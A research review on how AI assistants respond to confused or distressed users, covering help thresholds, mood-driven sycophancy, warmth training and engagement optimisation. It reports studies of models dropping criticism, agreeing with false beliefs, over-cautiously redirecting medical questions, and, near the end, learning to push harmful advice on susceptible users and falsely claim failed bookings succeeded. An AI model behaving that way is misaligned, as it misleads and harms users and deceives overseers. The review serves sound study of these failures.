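### A threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the user is confused, B the benefit of helping a confused user, and C the cost of giving the same response to a user who is not confused. Acting has an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. The assistant should act when

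pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C).

Suppose a detector is slightly better than those tested in classrooms, and 21% of its flags are right. If B is 3 and C is 1, the threshold is 25%, so the assistant should not act on the flags. Acting on 100 of them would gain 21 × 3 = 63 units and lose 79 × 1 = 79. If a lighter response lowers C to 0.5 while B stays at 3, the threshold falls to 0.5/3.5, or 14%, and acting becomes worthwhile.

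These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the rule favours responses that are easy to reverse and do little harm if the guess is wrong. But a lighter response may also help less. If halving the harm also halves the benefit, the threshold goes back to 25%. When the chance of confusion is 21%, a response with a harm of 0.5 is worth giving only if its benefit is above about 1.9.

The rule comes from decision theory. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated whether they wanted to schedule a meeting. He pointed out that the threshold for acting should change with the situation. It should be higher when the user is concentrating on another task, because unwanted help is then more disruptive, and lower when the user is in a hurry, because going without help is then a bigger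 problem.

Horvitz added asking as a third option. A question bothers an uninterested user less than an unwanted action does, but it helps an interested user less because they have to reply first. Suppose explaining again gains 3 points if the user is confused and loses 1 if they aren't, while asking gains 2 or loses 0.25. The assistant should then do nothing if the chance of confusion is below 11%, ask if it is between 11% and 43%, and explain again if it is above 43%. A flag that is right 21% of the time would justify a question.

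LookOut also did less when its confidence was lower. If it couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week. An assistant unsure whether the mortgage buyer is confused could add one plain sentence about amortization instead of rewriting the explanation.

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) tested a threshold for offering help that adjusted to each user. While 32 people answered general-knowledge questions, a program estimated mental overload from their skin conductance, their mouse movements and the difficulty of the question. When the estimate passed the threshold, a pop-up offered help, and people who accepted could select the words they wanted a language model to explain. The threshold fell sharply if someone answered wrongly without being offered help, and rose sharply if someone declined help and answered correctly.

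With this version, accuracy rose from 41% to 62%, and the program missed 22.9% of the cases where people needed help, down from 50.9%. The comparison versions moved the threshold in the wrong direction or at random. No comparison version offered help on every question, so the experiment doesn't show that the sensors were worth having. The program also had to know the right answers to adjust its threshold, so the method would be hard to use in open-ended chat.

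### Choosing a response

The table compares five possible responses. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Response | Cost to someone who isn't confused | Harm when the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a simpler version | One line to read | Little, because the user can ignore it |
| Ask "which part was unclear?" | One line to read, perhaps a reply | Little, though it may sound presumptuous |
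| Check understanding with a question | A minute of work | It may feel like an exam |
| Silently simplify the answer | Lost detail | The user may never know what is missing |
| Withhold the answer to make the user think | Lost time and no answer | The user may leave without what they came for |

An offer of help works best when it is specific. In the user study for *ProAgent* (2025), a system that offers help unprompted, participants preferred concrete information to being asked whether they needed help. The buyer might prefer "I can work through this using your loan as the example" to "Do you need help?"

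Even good help becomes irritating if it comes too often. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) describes a game assistant that commented whenever players changed something. Four of ten players disliked the interruptions, though they rarely objected to the advice. A chat assistant can offer help at the end of a reply, which interrupts less than a pop-up, but people would soon tire of such offers after every answer.

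Asking which part was unclear lets a confused user say where the problem is, but questions can also make people less careful with the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people recommendations for everyday decisions, such as renting an apartment. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. They were more satisfied than the other half, but they spent 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81, and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39%.

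Some of that acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations followed the preferences people had just given, while the other group got random options. The questions were about preferences, so asking users what they find unclear might not have the same effect.

A comprehension check burdens the user more than an offer does, but it can catch people who are mistaken without being confused, such as a buyer who thinks amortization is a monthly fee. It is most worthwhile when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. If B were 20 and C were 2 just before the buyer signed, the threshold would be only 9%.

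Withholding the answer is the hardest response to justify when the assistant is only guessing that the user is confused. It can cause productive confusion in someone who wants to learn, but many users just want to finish a task. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals and found that ways of working that preserved understanding tended to do so at the expense of task completion. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, argues that beginners may gain the most from AI help and also face the greatest risk to their skills. The user is better placed than a confusion detector to decide whether learning or finishing the task matters more.

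### When help for beginners hinders experts

Simplifying an answer without telling the user is risky because extra guidance can hinder people who already know the subject, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains the effect in terms of working memory. Guidance saves beginners from handling too many new ideas at once, but people who already have those ideas organised in memory must spend effort on material they don't need.

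The level of support can have a large effect on learning. According to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain blog post about a meta-analysis of 60 studies, beginners did about 0.51 standard deviations better with high support than with low support, while more knowledgeable learners did about 0.43 standard deviations worse.

Putting these figures into the rule gives a threshold of 0.43/(0.51 + 0.43), or 46%. A tutor that must choose between high and low support without asking should therefore choose high support only if it is at least 46% sure that the learner is a beginner. The probability that a learner is a beginner is different from the probability that they are confused, since an expert can be confused and a beginner can be following well. The figures also come from studies of teaching, so the threshold for a chatbot's answers could be quite different.

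Extra support doesn't always harm experts. *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) describes a geometry experiment in which worked examples helped less knowledgeable learners and made no significant difference to the others. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) reports an experiment in which the reversal appeared when the 93 students had to apply what they had learned to something new, but not when they only had to remember it.

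The researchers in that experiment made some students "experts" by giving them a better introductory text. Apparently, one good explanation can be enough to stop someone being a beginner for these purposes. An assistant that decided early in a conversation that the buyer needed simple answers could soon be wrong.

An assistant also can't simplify an answer just by shortening it, because Wang and colleagues found no fixed link between an answer's length or readability and signs of difficulty. Cutting the loan schedule might remove the example that would have made amortization clear.

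### Holding back advice so that people keep listening

Unneeded help may also do harm later, because people who keep getting it may stop paying attention. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) built a mathematical model of this problem. At each step, a simulated person makes a decision on a familiar or unfamiliar task, and an AI either gives advice or stays silent.

The person's "engagement" is the chance that they follow advice, which differs from both task engagement and product engagement. The AI can observe the type of task and whether each decision was correct, but it has to infer the person's engagement.

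In the main simulation, each piece of unneeded advice cuts that willingness by 30%, so three in a row would take it from 1 to 0.34. Advice that prevents a mistake closes 30% of the gap to 1, which would then raise it to 0.54. So does a mistake made without advice or after ignoring it. A correct decision made without advice doesn't change it. The AI simulates possible futures and picks the action expected to produce the most correct decisions, giving later decisions slightly less weight.

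In a simulation, a person always got familiar tasks right and got unfamiliar ones right 30% of the time. The type of task changed every 20 steps. Over 100 steps, 91% of decisions were correct with the planned advice strategy, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. The planned strategy gave no advice on familiar tasks, which kept the simulated person willing to listen when the tasks became unfamiliar.

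The researchers also varied the settings one at a time, and the lead over constant advice ranged from about 6 percentage points to nothing:

| Setting | Planned advice | Constant advice | No advice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Default settings | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| Willingness changes more slowly | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| Person gets 90% of familiar tasks right | 82.5% | 80.6% | 60.1% |
| Person gets 80% of familiar tasks right | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |

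In the last row, the best strategy was to give advice every time. The model also makes the problem easier than a real assistant's, because the advice is always right and the AI knows which tasks the person finds familiar, which is close to what a confusion detector has to guess. Steyvers and Mayer did not test the model on people.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports that advising people only when it was likely to help led to better decisions than fixed ways of giving advice. People also responded more positively to the selective advice.

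*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how withholding advice affects whether people accept later advice. In the study, 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two. Among people who rated their own financial expertise highly, those from whom the AI had earlier withheld advice accepted it 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who had always received it.

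Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% with the silences and 73.4% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The silences were random, although the instructions described them as selective, so the experiment did not test whether an AI can choose the right moments to stay silent. But the results suggest that holding back may work for confident people and do nothing, or even backfire, for those who most want guidance.

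### Does holding back serve the user?

In Steyvers and Mayer's model, the AI is rewarded only when the person decides correctly, so keeping them willing to listen is a means to that end. *A Cognitive Framework for Timely AI Communication* (Steyvers, Mayer and Ayoub, 2025), an abstract of the same work, has a co-author from the Honda Research Institute. For a car's collision warnings, the company's and the user's interests largely coincide. A driver who hears needless alarms in their own garage may ignore a real one on the road.

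The interests can diverge when the advice is sometimes wrong, because a person who is more willing to follow advice will also follow more bad advice. The strategy can also sacrifice some decisions to improve others. When the simulated person got 90% of familiar tasks right, the best strategy gave advice only half the time, so it probably let some avoidable mistakes happen on those tasks. Overall accuracy still improved, but the model counts all mistakes equally, and a buyer would not want an assistant to leave a loan error uncorrected to make them more likely to follow its travel advice.

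If a company rewarded the same planning method for return visits instead of correct decisions, the assistant could withhold help whenever that made people more likely to come back.

### Asking instead of guessing

An assistant can avoid guessing by letting users choose, either with "simpler" and "more detail" buttons under every answer or with a level they set once and can change later. That way nobody gets unwanted help, experts still get the detail, and the developer doesn't have to build a confusion detector. LookOut's users could set the thresholds themselves, or turn off automatic help and click an icon when they wanted it. The assistant could also have given the buyer a one-sentence definition first and the formula afterwards, which would have suited the buyer if they were bored and perhaps also if they were lost.

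The main objection is that confused people often don't ask for help, or don't know what to ask. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) points out that help on request works only if people recognise that they need it. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) cites a review that found students often fail to seek help when they need it. Some who do seek it keep requesting hints until the answer appears. Liu and colleagues note that often fewer than 10% of survey respondents use optional clarifications.

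Beginners may also be worse at choosing how much support they need. In *Personalization through adaptivity or adaptability?*, Chernikova, Sommerhoff and colleagues combined studies of learning through simulations in higher education, mostly in medicine. When learners controlled the support but not the order of tasks, simulations improved learning by 0.27 standard deviations for those with little prior knowledge and 1.33 for those with more. When the system controlled the support, the improvements were 0.92 and 1.02. But the 0.27 and 1.33 figures each come from only two studies, so this is weak evidence at best.

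A confusion detector has to do better than a button users can press for a simpler reply, not just better than doing nothing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 turns come from confused users, and 10 of those users press the button. A detector that catches 70 of the confused users and raises 270 false alarms might help 35 if half accepted its offer, which is 25 more than the button helps. If helping one user counts as 3 units of benefit, each needless offer must do less than about 0.28 units of harm for the detector to be worthwhile. A short line at the end of a reply might stay below that limit, but a pop-up probably wouldn't.

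An assistant could give everyone a help button and offer help itself only when the signs of confusion are strong. It could also make fewer offers to people who keep declining them. Liu and colleagues' program did this even when the person who declined then got the answer wrong, so it would have offered less help to someone too embarrassed to accept it.

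## Does knowing how a user feels make an assistant less honest?

Knowing how a user feels can make an assistant less honest. When researchers added a note about the user's mood, language models became less likely to criticise what the user had done, especially if the user was lonely or distressed. Some models changed much more than others, though, and a reply can be both sympathetic and critical.

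Suppose the mortgage buyer writes that they have had an awful month, are desperate to get this house, and plan to skip the building inspection to speed things up. The assistant can acknowledge the awful month and warn them gently about skipping the inspection without being sycophantic, because this changes only its tone. If it leaves out the warning or calls the plan reasonable, it is being sycophantic, because it has departed from its own assessment to please the buyer. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because of sycophancy.

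Sycophancy about facts is fairly easy to measure, because researchers can check the answers. Personal advice often has no agreed answer, and a model that disagrees with most people may just have different standards. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared each model with itself.

### The same post from a stranger and from the user

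The researchers took 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Seven models first evaluated each post as a stranger's, five times with slightly different instructions, and the researchers used the majority verdict. Each model then received the same post as a message from its user, with no instructions. GPT-4.1 labelled whether each reply suggested that the writer had acted wrongly, and its labels agreed well with human raters' (a kappa of 0.78).

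In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as a bully from college, keeps quiet about it and pushes the jury towards a conviction. A model that read this as a stranger's story called the juror's behaviour highly unethical and possibly illegal. When it answered the juror directly, it said more mildly that jurors should be impartial. When given a note that the user had been sad lately, it wrote that some satisfaction at the outcome was understandable.

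Between 27.7% and 46.3% of critical judgements disappeared when the models answered the user. The table shows the two ends of that range and GPT-5, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Model | Stranger judged wrong | Criticism missing for the user | Stranger not judged wrong | Criticism added for the user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 175 | 81 (46.3%) | 25 | 1 (4.0%) |
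| GPT-5 | 143 | 58 (40.6%) | 57 | 2 (3.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 188 | 52 (27.7%) | 12 | 0 |

Random variation between replies can't explain this, because it would also have added criticism fairly often. The wording of the prompts could explain part of it, since the researchers asked for an evaluation of the stranger but pasted in the user's post without asking for one. There were also only two labels, so a reply that gave no verdict counted as uncritical. However, people post on that forum to get a verdict, so a reply without one is a poor answer.

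The effect of mood is easier to interpret, because the model answered the user both times and only the information about mood changed. The researchers added a sentence to the system prompt (background instructions from the developer) saying that the user had been feeling angry, sad, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic. Saying that the user had been feeling lonely raised the share of missing criticisms by 12.9 percentage points on average, and saying that the user had been feeling distressed raised it by 10.3.

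Joy had the smallest effect, but it still raised the share by 7.8 points, more than half the effect of loneliness. Perhaps any mention of feelings makes a model more likely to reply the way people do when someone wants support. If so, a developer can't solve the problem just by hiding negative moods from the assistant.

The models differed widely. The share of criticisms that Gemini 2.5 Flash left out rose by 17 to 25 percentage points, depending on the mood, while Llama and Claude changed least. In another version of the experiment, the user mentioned the feeling in an earlier message, and the model replied before it received the post. But in that version, distress raised the share Claude left out by 16 points, to about 44%. GPT-4o changed little in either version.

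Claude may have responded more strongly to a person's own words than to a background note. It may also have been influenced by its own reply to the user's disclosure, which stayed in the conversation, because a model that has just written something sympathetic may continue in the same way. A developer who tested only background notes would have missed most of this effect.

Background notes, which resemble what an assistant with a memory might store about someone, have a different risk. A note that a user is lonely could keep softening the assistant's judgements long after the user has stopped feeling lonely.

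### Avoiding the question

An assistant can also be sycophantic without agreeing. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 posts from r/TrueUnpopularOpinion, where people share views they expect others to reject. This time a reply could agree, partly agree, disagree or take no position.

Without any mention of mood, the models often moved one step towards the user's view. Llama turned 46.8% of its disagreements into partial agreement and 39.5% of its partial agreements into full agreement. Models almost never went straight from disagreement to full agreement.

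Negative moods mostly made the models take no position, and generally made them less likely to move from partial to full agreement. The share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned into no position rose by 63 percentage points when the user was angry and by 58 when the user was distressed. GPT-4o had disagreed with only about 38 of the posts, so these increases represent roughly 24 and 22 posts.

The researchers call this evasive sycophancy. For example, when someone complained about political hypocrisy and cited hostile comments they had seen online, models replied that online discussions can become heated. Gemini often restated the user's opinion and added that the issue was complex. DeepSeek tended to shift to the user's feelings, while GPT-5 sometimes asked open-ended questions.

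Users may find evasion harder to notice than flattery, because a reply that takes no side can look balanced. Evasion is also harder for developers to detect. A question can be the right response when the assistant doesn't know what the user means, so a test that penalised every question would discourage useful ones. Developers would need to see whether the assistant gives its view after the user answers, but the experiment stopped at one reply.

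Replies that took no position contained the most emotional language. But replies that disagreed also contained quite a lot, so the models could already combine sympathy with criticism.

The experiment differs from ordinary use. In a longer conversation, a user could ask for a straight answer or push back against criticism, and either might change what the assistant says. The mood notes were also simple labels, whereas a real assistant would often have to guess, and a wrong guess could soften its judgement of someone who was calm. The seven moods did not include confusion or boredom, and a note that someone is confused might lead only to a simpler explanation. The researchers tested seven models between January and May 2026, and newer models have since replaced most of them.

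Newer models seem better at giving distressed people practical help. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, wrote 230 requests for advice and collected replies from 18 models. They used a "deletion test", in which raters ignored every purely supportive sentence and judged whether a useful answer remained. Some requests involved both distress and a fact that ruled out the obvious answer. Small open-weight models failed on 33.3% of these, GPT-4o on 3.1% and GPT-5.4 on none.

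A reply can pass the deletion test and still be sycophantic, since an assistant can praise a bad plan and then explain in detail how to carry it out. In a separate set of 80 replies, raters found 28 sycophantic ones, and only three of those failed the deletion test.

### Training a model to be warm

A developer can also train an assistant to be more sympathetic without telling it anything about a particular user. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests how this affects factual answers. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping the content the same, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. The models then answered questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

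Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the claim, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

Any extra training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth caused most of the damage. Telling the models to be warm, without training them, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

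Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on similar conversations, using either the original replies or warm versions. The original replies often lowered test scores as much as the warm ones. Llama 3.1 8B lost 9 points on a test of common falsehoods with either version, while a small DeepSeek model lost 27 points in mathematics with the original replies and 23 with the warm ones. The researchers blame the mismatch between long training chats and short test questions.

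Both findings could be right, because the cold-style test used much larger models. Small models may lose accuracy with almost any extra training. In the warmth experiment, the smallest model, also Llama 3.1 8B, was the only one whose score fell on a broad test of knowledge. For larger models, the cold-style comparison is still good evidence that warmth reduces accuracy.

The effect of a user's mood on factual answers is less clear. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to test questions, their models became slightly less sycophantic and more honest, but medical reasoning got worse in five of six cases. The original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes suggested crisis support instead of answering the medical question. So an assistant that reacts to distress can fail users by being too cautious, as well as by flattering them.

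### What sycophantic advice does to people

Bad advice about a quarrel can also harm the other person in it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving or disapproving chatbot.

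Approval made people less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and by 10%, or about half a point on a seven-point scale, in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Yet people rated the approving replies more highly, and their stated likelihood of returning for similar advice was 13% higher.

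One experiment tested both warm, human-like replies and neutral, machine-like ones. Tone made no detectable difference to people's willingness to make amends, and approval had much the same effect in either style, so making a sycophantic assistant sound more formal would probably not help.

These experiments compared approval with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply, because people often took neutral replies as approval. More apologies aren't always better either, since a chatbot given only one side of a real quarrel can't determine who was at fault.

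Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot for comparison in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, removing affirming language from its replies. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. This makes it more likely that disapproval produced some of the earlier difference, although blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise.

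The main studies, with 3,075 people, measured how people feel about human company after talking to a chatbot. In one, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot and then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those whose chatbot was sycophantic expected to need slightly more effort (0.18 standard deviations) to make that person understand. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

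A longer study assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with human company at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they did not spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and three weeks is too short to show whether it would grow or fade.

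The researchers think satisfaction fell because the chatbot set a high standard for feeling understood. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary how understood people felt separately from sycophancy, so something else about the conversations could have caused the drop.

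In the last study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose works reasonably well for the length or difficulty of an answer, but it does little to protect them from flattery, because many people would choose to be flattered.

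### Is the criticism postponed or lost?

People also soften criticism for someone in distress, and they are often right to. A friend who hears about a quarrel on the evening of a funeral may just listen, then suggest an apology a week later. Suggesting it that evening would be honest but unkind, and the grieving person might not take it in.

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions among ChatGPT users. People dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirming replies, and the researchers argue against eliminating sycophancy entirely. Because the study relies on Reddit posts, it can show that people value these replies but not whether they benefit from them.

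Assistants can also offer too little comfort. In Ariel and Laban's scenarios where a person wanted only emotional support, unrequested problem-solving took over in 8.2% of replies from leading models and 41.9% of those from Mistral 7B. An assistant that immediately criticised every user would make this problem worse.

But the comparison with a kind friend holds only if the criticism comes later. The friend will remember the quarrel and see the person again, but an assistant may never get another message about it and may have no record of it in a new conversation. The user may also act before the criticism arrives. If the buyer has to decide about the inspection tomorrow, the assistant needs to warn them today, even if they have had an awful month.

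The Reddit experiment can't show whether the missing criticisms were postponed or lost, because it ended after one reply. Researchers could find out by continuing the conversations and having the user ask directly, "Was I wrong?" The criticism was only postponed if the assistant then gives the same judgement it made of the stranger, but it was lost if the assistant says the user did nothing wrong, which would mislead someone who wanted to know. Researchers could also check whether the assistant ever raises the matter itself, since many users would never ask.

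An assistant can delay criticism honestly by mentioning that it has some. If a user describes a quarrel, for example, it might sympathise, say it sees part of the quarrel differently, and offer to explain whenever they like. This may hurt the user a little, but they can't ask for criticism they don't know exists.

*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) reports that people expect more objective and informative answers from AI than from other people, even when the question is the same. Models learn largely from conversations between people, which may lead them to overestimate how often users want reassurance. When the researchers had models state their assumptions about users, the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". Altering the internal representations linked to these assumptions changed how sycophantic the replies were.

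Some of the dishonesty may therefore come from a wrong guess about what the user wants, even when the assistant is right about how they feel. For example, a distressed buyer may want a straight answer more than a calm buyer does.

### Training tone and judgement separately

Li and colleagues suggest separating empathic tone from judgement during training. For example, a developer could include sympathetic replies that disagree with the user as well as ones that agree, so that the model doesn't learn to associate sympathy with agreement. The warmth-training paper suggests something similar, with skilled therapists as a possible source of warm but honest disagreement, but leaves open whether this would work.

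The closest test so far is another experiment by Shi and colleagues. They trained three small models on 4,803 examples chosen to match the tests. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support and firm for questions that invited sycophancy. The table shows how often each model stayed honest under pressure and how often it avoided sycophancy:

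| Model and measure | Before training | Warm everywhere | Tone set by task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, honest | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B, honest | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, honest | 68% | 55% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not sycophantic | 3.7% | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, not sycophantic | 6.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, not sycophantic | 4.3% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

All three models were more honest when the tone depended on the task than when it was always warm. This is some evidence that uniform warmth makes models less honest, despite the paper's title. But the honesty test had only 125 questions, so the 7-point difference for DeepSeek could easily be due to chance. All three models were also still sycophantic more than 90% of the time.

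The experiment didn't really separate tone from judgement, because it paired resistance to sycophancy with a firm tone. It taught the models when to be warm, but not how to disagree warmly. The buyer who wants to skip the inspection needs sympathy and a warning in the same reply.

Anthropic's results are more encouraging about training judgement. The company used a classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic then created training data on relationship guidance for its next models. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in that area, and it also improved in other areas. But this doesn't show that the replies stayed as warm, since a model could also become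 less sycophantic by being blunter with everyone.

The training method may matter as well as the examples. Ariel and Laban compared versions of OLMo-2, an open model, from successive stages of its training. In scenarios with both distress and a hard fact, the model offered comfort instead of practical help in 52.3% of replies, both before and after it was trained on example replies. That fell to 13.8% after it was trained on preferences between pairs of replies. The warmth experiment used only example replies, so it may overstate the harm warmth does in commercial assistants that go through more elaborate training.

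A developer could also separate the two without retraining the model. The assistant could first assess the buyer's plan without any information about the buyer's mood, then use the mood only to decide how to word the assessment. This would take longer and cost more, and the wording step could still weaken the warning. The developer could check for that by comparing the final reply with the original assessment, much as in the Reddit experiment.

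## What happens when an assistant is trained to keep people engaged?

An assistant trained to keep people engaged will probably succeed, though perhaps partly by flattering them or making it awkward to leave. In live tests, companies have increased return visits by favouring replies that seemed likely to bring people back. The evidence of harm comes mostly from simulations, short experiments and the chat logs of people who say a chatbot harmed them, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

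### How a measure becomes a target

Suppose a company counts how many users return within a day. The count affects what the assistant writes only once the company acts on it. For example, it can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict from a reply whether the user will return. The company can then generate several replies to each message and show the user the one that the reward model rates most likely to bring them back. It can also train the assistant to give high-scoring replies more often.

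The reward model learns to favor any behavior that correlates with users returning, whether it is good or bad for them. If a muddled explanation of amortization brings someone taking out a mortgage back two hours later to ask again, the log records the return visit as a success.

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, openly optimised for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled replies in old conversations by whether the user kept talking afterwards, and trained a small model to predict the label. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score. Conversations became up to 70% longer.

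The researchers also compared three scorers over 30 days. The table shows the change relative to using no scorer:

| What the scorer predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The scorer that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. People seem to have come back more for replies they liked than for replies that kept them typing. A company that wants loyal users therefore has a commercial reason not to maximise session length. But neither column measures whether people were better off, and Irvine and colleagues assumed that users who stay longer find the chatbot more captivating.

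Meta has used a similar prediction to choose between versions of an assistant. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that predicts whether a user will start a new session within six hours. Each candidate version replies at the same 4,832 points in past conversations, and the researchers convert the difference in average classifier scores into a predicted effect on engagement. In 113 comparisons from eight later live experiments, these predictions had an F1 of 81% and never contradicted the direction of a significant result.

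Meta used the classifier's scores to choose among versions saved at different stages of training and to tune system prompts, but did not use the classifier as a training reward. This is weaker optimisation than training on the scores directly, though repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring option still moves an assistant towards whatever the classifier scores highly.

### Why the target rewards a user model

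Return visits are hard to optimise directly because a single reply has little effect on whether someone comes back next week. A prediction of whether they will return is therefore almost the same for a good reply as for a bad one. Developers can get a stronger signal by predicting how the user will react over the next few messages, which requires a model of the user.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes training Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, to keep users engaged. The method uses a model that predicts 39 user behaviours, such as agreeing, complaining, gaining an insight, writing at length and returning within a few days. In conversations with simulated users, choosing replies by predicted return visits alone improved retention less than half as much as choosing them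 by a mix of 26 signals.

Choosing replies for agreement alone achieved 95% of the gain, so a developer who looked only at retention would have had little reason to avoid flattery. Signs of distress also fell, but users wrote shorter messages, and the researchers think they were disclosing less rather than feeling better. An assistant rewarded for making users seem less distressed could therefore learn to discourage them from talking about their distress. Choosing replies that drew longer messages produced more distress and rumination.

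In the simulations, the mix of 26 signals had no statistically significant effect on distress or negative feelings. Zhu and colleagues rejected another mix with higher predicted retention because it made users write less. In a live test, a version of Ash trained on the chosen mix increased retention and signs of therapeutic progress, such as users gaining insights.

Even a carefully chosen reward can have different effects once a model trains on it. When the researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning on the same mix, its replies grew from 116 to 253 words with little useful content added, and simulated users disengaged more. The live test also didn't measure symptoms of depression because, according to Zhu and colleagues, symptom surveys burden users and many people drop out of them, while the app logs every return automatically. Other companies have the same reason to optimise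 for data that is easy to collect.

A user model also lets an assistant treat people differently. Imagine that 100 people say they are tempted to start taking drugs again. Ninety-eight would give a thumbs-up to an honest warning, and two would give one only to encouragement. An assistant that can't tell them apart gets the most thumbs-up, 98, by warning everyone. One that can tell them apart gets 100 by encouraging the two, so the extra thumbs-up come only from the people it harms.

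In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful advice. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft in that group while advising everyone else appropriately. It learned to pick out these users without a purpose-built detector. In the main experiment, background notes hinted that they were gullible, but the model also learned to target them without that hint.

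Ordinary tests would probably miss this. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. If it behaved badly in half of its conversations with those users, 1% of all its conversations would be bad. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 37% chance of seeing no bad ones, and would otherwise usually see only one or two.

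Attempts to fix the problem helped only partly. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores. In another setting, the model had learned to claim that failed travel bookings had succeeded. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped these false claims, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

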